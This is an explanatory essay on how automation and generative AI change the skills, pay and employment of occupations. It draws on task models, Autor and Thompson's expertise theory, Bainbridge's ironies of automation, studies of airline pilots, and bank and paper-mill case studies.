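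A tool can change an occupation without fully taking over any of its tasks. *The Nature of Technological Change 1960-2016*, by Cavounidis, Dicandia and colleagues, gives the example of the IBM Selectric, an electric typewriter introduced in 1961. Secretaries still had to type, but they could type faster and so had more time for planning and communicating. Cavounidis and colleagues used official job ratings and found that changes in skills within occupations were often much larger than those caused by movement between occupations.

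### Did demand for cognitive work fall after 2000?

The 2003 model predicts that demand for nonroutine cognitive work will keep rising as computers get cheaper. Computers kept getting cheaper after 2000, but Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argued in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (2016) that this demand then began to fall. They explained that firms need many skilled people to build and install a new technology, but fewer once it is in place. Graduates who could no longer find demanding jobs took less demanding ones, and pushed less educated workers into even less demanding jobs or out of work.

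This would also explain why low-paid employment grew in the 2000s without a new wave of automation in middle-paid jobs. It is another reason not to judge how skilled a job is by the education of the person doing it.

The ratings that Cavounidis and colleagues used partly support the idea of a reversal. Within occupations, the use of abstract skills rose between 1960 and 1983 but fell between 1995 and 2016, while the use of social skills grew in both periods. The later ratings come from O\*NET, which isn't designed to track change, and they can't show whether the fall began in 2000. Autor also found that professional, managerial and technical employment grew strongly from 1999 to 2007, which counts against a general collapse in professional work. Beaudry, Green and Sand could still be right, because the number of graduates who want such jobs can grow faster than the number of jobs.

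### Displacement and new tasks

In the 2003 formula, nonroutine labour always receives a share b of income, however cheap computers become. The model can't describe a computer that learns to do nonroutine work. Its list of tasks is also fixed, although web designers and MRI technicians do work that didn't exist in 1950. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo dealt with both problems in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). In their model, automation moves existing tasks from people to machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call displacement, while other inventions create new tasks in which people have an advantage.

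Suppose production consists of 100 tasks that each receive 1% of income, and people do 60 of them. If machines take over ten, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 50%. Automation also lowers costs and increases output, so workers' total pay can still rise, but here only if output grows by more than a fifth. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces won't raise output that much. If ten new tasks for people then replace ten old ones that machines did, workers' share returns to 60%.

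New tasks therefore determine the long-run result. Higher output can compensate workers for one round of automation, but if machines keep taking over tasks and no new ones appear, workers' share of income keeps falling. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation makes labour cheaper relative to machines, so inventors have less reason to automate further and more reason to develop tasks that use people. This could restore the balance, but how far it does so depends on how easy each kind of invention is, which the theory can't determine.

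*Automation and New Tasks* (2019) estimated how displacement by automation and the creation of new tasks each changed demand for labour in the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced demand by about 0.5% a year and new tasks raised it by about the same amount. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced it by about 0.7% a year, while new tasks raised it by only about 0.35%. The paper inferred these effects from labour's share of each industry's income, without observing tasks directly. It counted a fall in that share as displacement when the fall was larger than prices and wages could explain, and a rise beyond what they could explain as new tasks. Workers' loss of bargaining power could also lower labour's share, and the method might count it as automation.

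Records of job titles provide more direct evidence. David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that most Americans now work in specialties that appeared after 1940. Until 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, it has been mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. New tasks can therefore keep people employed without helping the workers automation displaced.

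### Why didn't routine wages fall?

In the worked example, the routine wage halves, but in practice employment in many routine occupations shrank while wages held up. Salvatori notes that pay across occupations polarised in the United States during the 1990s, but not in Germany or Canada. If computers were reducing demand for routine workers in all three countries, their pay should have fallen behind in Germany and Canada too.

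One possible reply is that an occupation's average wage can rise because its lower-paid workers have left. Suppose an employer pays $20 for each unit of routine work. Half the workers do one unit an hour and earn $20, and the other half do 0.6 units and earn $12, so the average is $16. Computers then lower the price to $18 a unit. The slower workers would now earn $10.80, so they leave for cleaning jobs that pay $11. The remaining workers' pay falls from $20 to $18, but the average wage in the occupation rises from $16 to $18.

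Autor, Katz and Kearney recognised that their model allows this, and that the observed wage in routine jobs could therefore rise or fall. That makes average wages a poor test of the theory, because either result would fit. A better test would follow the same people over time, since those who remain in routine work should earn less for the same output. The model also treats all routine labour as interchangeable, so it can't distinguish a clerk who loses the easiest part of the job from one who loses the part that took years to learn. Later work proposed this difference as an answer to the wage puzzle.

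## Why does the same automation raise skill in one occupation and lower it in another?

Autor and Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that which tasks a machine takes over matters as much as how many. In their account, a job that loses its easiest tasks becomes more demanding and better paid but employs fewer people, and losing the hardest tasks has the opposite effects.

Expertise here means the capability to perform particular tasks, and it earns a premium only if it is both useful and scarce. In a lecture also called *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare two American jobs that prevent collisions. Median annual earnings are $137,380 for air traffic controllers and $36,370 for crossing guards. Both jobs are useful, but far more people could work as crossing guards.

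### Ranked expertise and bundled tasks

In the model, expertise is ranked, so anyone who can do a task can also do every less expert one, but not the reverse. Tasks are also bundled. Each worker in an occupation must do every task that machines don't, so nobody can enter without being able to do the most expert remaining task. In the 2003 task model, tasks weren't bundled, so each could go to whoever did it most cheaply.

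Suppose a job consists of three tasks with expertise ratings of 2, 5 and 8.

| | Tasks left for the worker | Average expertise | Expertise needed to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 2, 5 and 8 | 5 | 8 |
| A machine does the 2 | 5 and 8 | 6.5 | 8 |
| A machine does the 8 | 2 and 5 | 3.5 | 5 |

Suppose a job consists of three tasks that require expertise of 2, 5 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a worker must be able to do all of them. Each product takes one hour of each task, so automating either the easiest or the hardest task cuts the labour from three hours to two, and each worker can make 50% more. If workers' expertise is spread evenly across the scale, 20% of them qualify at first. When a machine does the easiest task, the same 20% qualify, and their higher output raises their pay. When it does the hardest, half of all workers qualify. Some of them move in from worse-paid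 jobs and gain, but their competition can push pay below its old level, leaving the original workers worse off even though each produces more.

In the formal model, machines take over the least expert tasks first, then progressively more expert ones. An occupation's pay rises as machines take over its less expert tasks. When they take over its most expert task, only generic work that anyone can do remains, so pay drops suddenly to the level of other unskilled jobs and employment jumps.

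The table also shows a gap in the explanation for falling employment. When a machine takes over the task rated 2, average expertise rises but the entry requirement stays at 8, so everyone who could do the job before still can. In the formal model, employment in such an occupation stays constant and falls only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter. Autor and Thompson also give a looser account, in which fewer people qualify because the remaining work is harder. That account needs a further condition, such as new tasks rated above 8, or weaker workers who had previously relied on doing the easy tasks. The second would contradict the assumption that everyone does the whole bundle of tasks.

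### Two kinds of clerk

Autor and Thompson's main example is a pair of office jobs that both involved a lot of routine work in 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and compiled tables, while inventory clerks kept stock records and calculated prices. Computers took over much of this work in both occupations. Accounting clerks lost mostly the less expert part of their work and were left with problems and decisions that required specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part and were left mainly with counting, stocking and weighing.

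| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46% more. The combination of more jobs and lower pay for inventory clerks is easier to explain if more people had become able to do the work. The growth of warehouses could explain why employers wanted more inventory clerks, but higher demand on its own should have raised their pay.

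Automation's effect on skill can also change within one occupation. *Beyond Job Displacement*, a less technical essay by Autor and Thompson, describes how software at companies such as Amazon removed much of the thinking from warehouse work. If robots now take over the physical tasks, the remaining jobs could become more technical, better paid and scarcer. This is a forecast, but it follows from the model, in which the effect depends on which part of the job is automated next.

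The lecture also gives the examples of proofreaders and taxi drivers. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of proofreaders fell by 60% while their hourly pay rose by 44%, compared with 20% in other occupations. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose to about three and a half times its 1980 level, mostly after 2000, while their pay rose by only 16%. Satellite navigation made it less important to know the streets, which fits the model. But ride-hailing companies also created new demand and often avoided the licensing rules for taxis. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the expertise a job requires depends partly on such regulation. A job can therefore become easier to enter, or stay hard to enter, for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of its tasks.

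### Measuring expertise by rare words

To test the model on more than a few occupations, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that didn't require anyone to judge each task. They based it on the idea that specialists develop words for things they discuss often and other people rarely mention. An economist can say "elasticity" to a colleague but needs a phrase to explain it to a stranger. The US government writes its job descriptions largely for job seekers and careers advisers, so it presumably uses a rare word, such as "conduit" for electricians, only when avoiding it would take many more words. Rare words in a description should therefore indicate a task that few people know how to do.

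Autor and Thompson took the frequency of words from a guide based on 60,000 samples of school and college texts. Its index is:

SFI = 10 × (log U + 4)

U is the number of times a word appears per million words, adjusted for how evenly it is spread across subjects, and the logarithm is to base 10. The adjustment separates "elasticity", which mostly appears in economics, from "pernicious", which is rare but could appear almost anywhere. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" about a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtracted each score from 100, so that a higher number meant more expertise, then averaged the results over the words in each task and over the tasks in each occupation. They also adjusted scores that conflicted with a list of 3,000 words familiar to nine- and ten-year-olds.

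Occupations with higher scores pay more. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 16 log points more pay in 1980 (roughly 18%) and 31 in 2018 (roughly 36%). Controlling for workers' education and broad type of occupation reduced these differences to 7 and 12 log points. The score therefore overlaps with education but seems to add some information about pay.

Some individual scores are wrong. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists but earn less than half as much. A vehicle tester's task of applying a pass or fail sticker scores far above average, while a physicist's task of devising procedures to test materials scores low because all its words are common. Managers with higher scores tend to earn less, apparently because descriptions of senior jobs are vague.

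Errors like these matter less in a study of change if an occupation's description is equally vague in both years. A more worrying possibility is that the measure exaggerates the expertise of tasks that arrived with computers, because the word guide reflects American schooling in the 1980s, when computing vocabulary was less familiar. One of the highest scores in Autor and Thompson's examples is for an online merchant's task of choosing where to list products. This bias would affect added tasks more than removed ones, so the results for removed tasks are probably more reliable.

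The 2026 lecture includes a test within occupations, using a 2008 survey in which 1,295 workers described their duties in their own words. Workers who used rarer words earned more, but when Autor and Thompson compared people in the same occupation with similar education, experience and backgrounds, the association fell by about three-quarters and was only marginally significant. Some people may also simply write with a larger vocabulary. The measure therefore seems better at distinguishing occupations than at distinguishing workers in the same occupation.

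### What changed in 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson compared the tasks in the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those in the 2018 version of O\*NET, for 303 occupations covering nearly all American civilian employment. Because the two sources almost never describe a task in the same words, the researchers used a language model to convert each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They chose a cut-off for similarity by checking 600 proposed matches by hand. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977.

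The method compared removed tasks only with other 1977 tasks, and added tasks only with other 2018 tasks, so that a change in writing style would not look like a change in work. But it can still count a new tool as a new task. For file clerks, it counted operating a keypunch as removed and entering data into computer systems as added, although both are ways of putting information into a machine.

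The estimates below are for changes per decade. Each row holds the other kind of change constant.

| Change in the occupation's tasks | Change in pay | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

A change in the number of tasks in an occupation works like a shift in demand for workers. When an occupation gains tasks, employers hire more people and pay them more. A change in the expertise required works like a shift in the supply of workers. When the work requires more expertise, fewer people can do it, so employers pay more and hire fewer people. Economists who look only at how much of a job a machine can do may therefore wrongly predict whether pay or employment will rise or fall.

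The estimates also support the prediction that changes in pay depend on how expert the added or removed tasks are, not only on how many there are. Pay tended to rise in occupations that lost relatively inexpert tasks or added expert ones, and to fall in those that lost expert tasks or added inexpert ones. The evidence on employment comes mostly from removed tasks, because the estimate for added tasks is too imprecise to be much use.

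Change in expertise alone accounts for only about 3.5% of the variation in occupations' pay growth and 2.3% of the variation in their employment growth. These shares must be low partly because the measure of expertise is crude, but trade, changing tastes and the number of tasks also affected occupations. The model is therefore better for explaining why two similar occupations diverged than for forecasting what will happen to any particular one.

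### The puzzle of routine wages

Employment in many routine occupations shrank while pay held up, which was hard to explain with the 2003 task model. Autor and Thompson argue that routine tasks were the expert part of some jobs and the supporting part of others. Jobs that lost their expert tasks to computers became easier to enter and paid less, while jobs that lost supporting tasks became more specialised and paid more. Average pay across these occupations therefore showed no consistent decline.

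Automation could have opposite effects on accounting clerks and payroll clerks, whose pay was similar in 1980, at the 28th and 33rd percentiles. According to the lecture, removing every routine task would raise the expertise of the remaining work by about two standard deviations for accounting clerks and lower it by about the same amount for payroll clerks.

Autor and Thompson made this calculation for 300 occupations. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to classify the tasks, and agreed with it in 89 of the 100 cases they checked. Routine tasks made up half of all tasks in 1977 and about a third in 2018. Losing all routine tasks would raise expertise in roughly half of the occupations and lower it in the rest. Pay then moved in the predicted direction in both groups.

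The prediction uses only the 1977 tasks, so later events in an occupation can't have influenced it. Autor and Thompson therefore call this a causal test. However, the differences in pay are about eight times as large as the table's estimates would predict from the accompanying changes in measured expertise. Either the measure misses most of the real change in expertise, or pay in these occupations also changed for other reasons. For example, employers may have started to pay more for nonroutine expertise everywhere, including in jobs that lost few tasks.

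The employment result also depends on which occupations are included. Across all 300, predicted gains in expertise had no clear relationship with employment. A strong negative relationship appeared only after Autor and Thompson excluded telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and operators of lathes and milling machines. Automation and imports had nearly eliminated them, while the model assumes that people keep some tasks in every occupation. Excluding these jobs is reasonable given that assumption, but the model doesn't cover occupations that disappear.

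Research on AI provides some similar evidence. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job postings in 39 countries. In the two and a half years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, wages rose slightly in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks.

### Saturated demand and broken bundles

The number of accounting clerks could also have fallen because businesses needed only so much accounting. Suppose software lets each clerk do 50% more work, but employers want only 20% more accounting. They then need 20% fewer clerks, even if just as many people are qualified. The model assumes that demand always grows enough to absorb the extra output, but Autor and Thompson acknowledge that saturated demand is a plausible alternative explanation.

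Rising pay is some evidence against saturated demand, since employers who need fewer clerks have less reason to pay them more. But average pay can also rise because less capable clerks have left. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who did each job from changes in what the same kind of worker earned. Both seemed to contribute, but the estimates were too imprecise to show how much. The case of the accounting clerks therefore fits the expertise model, but saturated demand could also explain it. The inventory clerks are stronger evidence for the model, because saturated demand can't explain why their employment nearly tripled.

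The assumption that certain tasks belong together is more fundamental. Autor and Thompson don't model why they do, but suggest that handing tasks to someone else is often costly. For example, professionals usually file their own travel expenses because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. By Babbage's principle, however, an employer saves money by separating out the easy tasks and giving them to lower-paid workers.

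Automation has different effects if an employer can split the job in the example into three. A machine that does the 8 then eliminates the expert's job without opening it to anyone else. A machine that does the 2 eliminates the lowest-paid job but doesn't make the expert more specialised, because the expert had already stopped doing that task. Employers split up machinists' tasks, for example, when they introduced numerical control. The expertise model is therefore most useful where tasks are hard to separate, and it can't predict when managers will decide to separate them.

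### New skills in German training

The model treats each worker's expertise as fixed, so it describes who can enter a job but not what people learn. *Expertise at Work* (Salomons, vom Baur and Zierahn-Weilage, 2025) examines how training changed in Germany, where most workers learn an occupation through an apprenticeship with a national, legally binding curriculum. The researchers collected 756 curricula issued since 1971 and used the wording of patents to identify occupations affected by new digital technology. A curriculum with one standard deviation more exposure to this technology was about a third more likely to be updated in a given year.

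Industrial clerks' training is a typical example. The 1978 curriculum covered processing offers and orders, and the 2002 update added electronic purchasing, standard software and teamwork. Such changes within occupations accounted for two-thirds of the decline in the routine content of vocational training between 1976 and 2021, and trainees choosing different occupations accounted for the rest. The average update removed almost 200 distinct words and added about 170, so workers were learning new things as well as losing old tasks. The additions reduced routine content more than the removals did.

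Salomons and colleagues estimated the effect on pay from 365 curriculum updates, comparing people who trained just before and after each one with people who trained in the same years for occupations whose curricula hadn't changed. New workers with the updated training earned 3.3% more on average, and 5.5% more when the update was closely connected with technology. These gains could partly reflect growing demand for the occupation, but demand usually changes gradually, whereas a new curriculum affects one year's trainees and not the previous year's.

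Workers aged 55 to 65 who were already in these occupations lost up to 9.7% of their pay when the newly trained workers arrived, partly because they moved to lower-paying firms. Younger workers with the old training didn't lose pay, but they changed occupations more often.

The losses among older workers are hard to reconcile with a single ranking of expertise. In the model, a worker who can do the most expert task in an occupation can do all the others. However, a clerk with thirty years' experience may know how to settle a supplier dispute but not how to use the new purchasing software, while a recent trainee may know only the software. Neither ranks above the other, and who earns more depends on which tasks the employer still needs a person to do.

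## What did earlier automation do to the people left to watch the machine?

Autor and Thompson's model treats a job as requiring more expertise once it loses its easiest tasks, and assumes that the worker can still do the hard ones. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had doubted that workers would keep this ability, because they maintain it partly by doing the easy tasks. She was writing about operators who monitored automatic equipment in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Their work is the closest older precedent for validation roles, since they controlled little directly but had to notice and correct the machine's faults.

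James Bright had described the operator of an automated machine as a watchman who needed hardly any skill. That may be true while the machine works, but Bainbridge was interested in what the operator needs when it fails.

### Bainbridge's ironies

She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to remove them from the plant, but the designer's own mistakes can be a major source of trouble. The designer also automates only what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with what may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. These usually include watching the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

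Operators need skill at the controls to take over from an automated system. Experienced operators can bring a process smoothly to a new temperature with a few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot, correct too far and overshoot again. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced again, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy adjustment. Operators mostly take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual, but long periods of watching are likely to have left them with less.

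Taking over from the machine also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. Operators learn this mainly by trying actions and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute, and they forget what they don't use. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have the same knowledge. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. In manually controlled plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly can't do that.

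Watching is difficult because attention fades when little happens. Bainbridge cited research by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial and report the occasional jump of twice the usual length. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge concluded that nobody can watch effectively for longer than that when very little happens. This is somewhat stronger than Mackworth's result, since his subjects still noticed most of the jumps, but serious faults in a plant are much rarer than the jumps were. Alarms can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

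An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks, the controller may let in more liquid and keep the level steady until the leak becomes too large to offset.

The last difficulty Bainbridge describes concerns computers that make decisions. A firm installs one because it decides faster or better than a person, and then asks a person to check its decisions. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the answer seems acceptable. If the firm bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no good basis for that judgement. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", but some decisions are easier to check than to make. For example, a railway timetable is hard to construct, but anyone can check that it doesn't send two trains to the same platform at once.

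*The ironies of human factors* (2025) disputes the idea that variation in how people perform is a fault to eliminate. It argues that the usual remedies for human error depend on people adapting to circumstances. If so, a designer who leaves operators no room to vary what they do may also remove their ability to deal with the unexpected.

### What airline pilots forgot

Bainbridge mostly reasoned from general findings about memory and skill, but research on pilots shows more directly which abilities fade. For a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of their position.

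Airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience, in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew with different parts of the automation switched off, and about every two minutes an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

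Their handling of the aircraft was mostly sound. An autopilot moves the controls, and a flight director shows a pilot how to move them. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised without either. When the pilots flew the arrival with both off, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds, compared with 8% on autopilot, and 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 2%. These differences were not statistically significant, although a test of 16 people could easily miss a modest decline. After an abandoned landing, the pilots did worse with some of the automation on. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when flying by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle, but only 2 of 32 without them.

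The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer, which normally tracks the aircraft and guides it along a programmed route. They had all trained to do this but no longer practised it.

| Error when navigating without the computer | Pilots who made it |
|---|---|
| Did not set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
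| Descended below the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Four pilots also read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. The others lost track of where they were and what came next, although nearly all the pilots could still operate the older radio equipment. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track was "flat-out intellectual work".

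The researchers then introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the system that would have identified them. The pilots almost always noticed something was wrong but often failed to work out what. When an altimeter lagged, five pilots didn't compare it with the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

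These results support Bainbridge more on mental skills than on manual ones, which seem to last if people learn them well at the start. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much anyone's ability had fallen. The test was also harder than a normal flight, because the copilot was told not to point out mistakes. The 1971 study did measure a decline, but after a complete break from flying. Together, the two studies make it likely that automation had weakened the mental skills of the pilots Casner and colleagues tested.

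The pilots' minds wandered 20% of the time with the flight computer on and 5% with it off, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow the computer's work keep their skills. But some people may be more easily distracted, and would make more mistakes even if they had never used automation.

### Paper mills run from a screen

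An operator who watches a screen may also acquire a new kind of skill. Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School described this in her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, which drew on several years of research in factories and offices. Workers in paper mills had judged pulp by touch and smell. After the mills installed computer controls, the workers sat in a control room and read numbers and graphics on terminals.

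Zuboff called the older ability action-centred skill. Workers learned it by watching and doing, and few could have explained what they knew. Working in the control room required what she called intellective skill, the ability to reason about a process from symbols. Operators had to work out what the figures meant for pulp they could no longer see, and whether their last command had done anything. At first, many operators distrusted the data and felt they had lost control.

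Zuboff argued that losing the old skill did not guarantee that anyone would gain the new one. A firm can use computers to automate, replacing people's actions. But computers also record what happens, and a firm can use that information to help its workers understand and improve the process, which Zuboff called "informating". At a mill she named Tiger Creek, production workers could at first see the same cost and price information as their managers and used it to make profitable changes, but the managers then cut off their access.

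In *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones summarises the theory that managers' authority rests partly on knowing more than their staff. A system that lets operators understand the process as well as their managers do threatens that authority, so managers may restrict access or use the data to monitor people instead. Zuboff found something similar in offices, where computers could have made clerks' work more intellectual but didn't, because managers and designers had concentrated on automation.

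A critical review, *I wouldn't bank on IT*, considered this explanation too subjective and objected that Zuboff's cases lacked economic context. The complaint is reasonable, since managers might also withhold information to protect commercial secrets or save on training. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), Zuboff expected the pursuit of efficiency to make most companies involve their workers in the long term. British workers' discretion later fell, which does not fit that forecast well, although it doesn't test her account of what happened in the mills. Few researchers have tried to test that account. Burton-Jones found that, of 186 articles in leading information systems journals that cited her book, 153 did so only in passing.

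### One cheque-imaging system in two departments

In Zuboff's account, the effect on skill depends on managers as well as machines. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied one technology in two departments of a large American bank, which they called Cabot Bank. They interviewed staff and observed their work. In 1994 the bank introduced a system that photographed every cheque and software that read the amounts.

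The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits. Before the change, a proof machine operator did the whole job of removing staples, typing in the amount of each cheque, checking the total against the deposit slip and finding any mistake. By 1999 the software could read about 57% of the cheques. Managers followed the equipment seller's standard plan and divided the remaining work into separate jobs.

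| Job | Hourly pay in 1998 dollars |
|---|---|
| Proof machine operator, before the change | $10.03 |
| Preparer, who removes staples and turns cheques the right way round | $9.51 |
| Keyer, who types in amounts the software couldn't read | $10 plus a bonus for speed and accuracy |
| Image balancer, who finds out why a deposit doesn't add up | $11.00 |

The best keyers earned $13.50 with their bonus. Most of the former operators became image balancers after 36 hours of classroom training and two weeks of support. Their new job paid more but covered only one of the tasks they used to do. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account by the same economists, adds that the number of workers needed per million cheques fell from 67 to 53.

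The upstairs department dealt with exceptions, such as overdrafts, requests to stop a payment and large cheques whose signatures had to be verified. Each clerk had handled one type of exception. If a customer wrote a cheque and then stopped it, three clerks might each search for the same piece of paper, and the bank might wrongly charge two fees. After consulting the clerks, managers reorganised the work so that one person dealt with every exception on a given account.

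This made the clerks' job broader and more skilled, with more decisions to make. They received 80 hours of training, and most moved up a pay grade. Average pay rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour after inflation, but the true rise was probably smaller, because the first figure leaves out the fifth of staff in more independent roles and the second seems to include them. The department needed 28% fewer people for the same work, and nearly all the lost positions had belonged to high school graduates. Managers also began to favour applicants with a college education, so some people who would once have got the job no longer did.

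Autor and colleagues think the nature of the work partly explains why jobs changed differently in the two departments. Images are easy to send from one worker to another, so the bank could divide deposit processing much as Babbage would have advised. Exceptions on the same account affect one another, so it helps for one person to see them all. But the technology did not determine how the jobs were designed. A manager said that some other banks with cheque imaging had kept their exceptions jobs narrow. Cabot began reorganising its exceptions department before the imaging system was running, and the reorganisation produced about two-thirds of the department's productivity gain. This is only one bank, and much of the information came from its managers, but the imaging system alone seems unlikely to have produced such different jobs.

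### When did watchers gain skill?

The exceptions clerks gained skill partly because they had plenty of exceptions to handle. The department's 470 people dealt with 65,000 a day, or nearly 140 each, so they were always practising. A pilot, by contrast, may never face a total airspeed failure in their career. Bainbridge likewise argued that frequent alarms give plant operators experience, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. Running a very reliable machine can still require great skill, even as the operator gradually loses it.

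Frequent practice isn't enough if the job is narrow. The keyers corrected the software's failures all day but practised only reading and typing amounts. The exceptions clerks saw everything that had gone wrong on an account and could act on it, much as Zuboff's mill workers could when they had the cost data. Where managers withheld information or split up the decisions, workers had less chance to learn how the whole process worked.

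Watching is also easier when the watcher doesn't have to find every error unaided. When the bank's software couldn't read an amount, it sent the image to a keyer, so nobody had to look through thousands of correct readings. Misread amounts were a bigger problem because the software gave no warning of them. Comparing the cheques with the deposit slip could expose some of these mistakes, but others reached customers and took a lot of work to correct. Setting the software to reject more doubtful cheques would have reduced these errors but given the keyers more to do.

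Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. If operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, she thought, the computer should use methods they can follow, at a speed they can keep up with, even if that makes it less efficient. She cited an experiment by A. R. Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's as well.

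## Has generative AI raised or lowered what jobs require?

The control systems Bainbridge wrote about, like the computers in the 2003 task model, followed rules that people had written down. This limited what the systems could do, because people can't state the rules behind much of what they know. A child learns to ride a bicycle by trying it and can't explain afterwards how to do it. The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and economists call the resulting obstacle to automation Polanyi's paradox.

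Generative AI largely avoids this obstacle because it learns from examples. Autor and Thompson describe an older kind of program that diagnoses illness from ten variables its designers chose. More data makes the program more accurate, but it never identifies an eleventh variable that matters. A machine-learning system can identify one, although it usually can't explain what it has learned.

The 2003 task model classed summarising a contract and writing software as nonroutine tasks, which meant that the people who did them were protected from automation. AI systems now do both. Researchers collected most of the evidence so far in 2025 or earlier, when employers had much less capable systems than those of late 2026.

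### What exposure scores measure

Most research on AI and jobs starts from an exposure measure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. In a widely copied study from 2024, Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a language model could greatly reduce the time needed for each task in O\*NET, then combined the answers into a score for each occupation.

*AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) compares many such measures and finds that they increasingly point to high-wage jobs, whereas earlier computers mostly replaced middle-paid work. About 5.5% of jobs in rich countries are highly exposed, compared with 0.4% in poor ones. In rich countries, the share is 8.5% for women and 3.9% for men.

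These scores describe what is technically feasible, and employers may be slow to act on it. Brookings, an American research institute, notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on actual AI use. The scores also don't show whether a job will need more skill or less. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts ride-hailing with accounting. Taxi drivers and accounting clerks could have had the same exposure score, although only the drivers lost the expert part of their work.

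Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that firms wanted fewer workers in an occupation when its tasks were more exposed to AI on average. The drop in demand was smaller when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could shift their effort to the others.

### Programmers, doctors and nurses

According to the expertise model, AI makes a job more demanding if it takes over the easier tasks and less demanding if it takes over the harder ones. Autor and Thompson expect both results among programmers. Senior engineers regard standard code and routine debugging as the easy part of their work. If AI does that part, they can focus on design and difficult problems, and their pay should rise. For junior engineers, writing working code is the part that takes expertise. If AI does that, people with a clear idea of what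 they want to build but little technical training can enter the field. Entry-level pay should fall, while the number of jobs may grow.

The prediction for senior engineers holds only while they are better than AI at design. If AI takes over design too, they lose their expert tasks as the juniors did.

In medicine, Autor and Thompson expect AI that can diagnose complex conditions to weaken doctors' control over diagnosis, which could lower their pay. Nurse practitioners, who are often not allowed to make such diagnoses, could take on some of the work and earn more. Diagnosis would then require less skill, but the nurse practitioner's job would include more advanced work. This change depends on the law as well as the technology, and Autor and Thompson expect medical associations to resist it.

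### When AI makes a task easier

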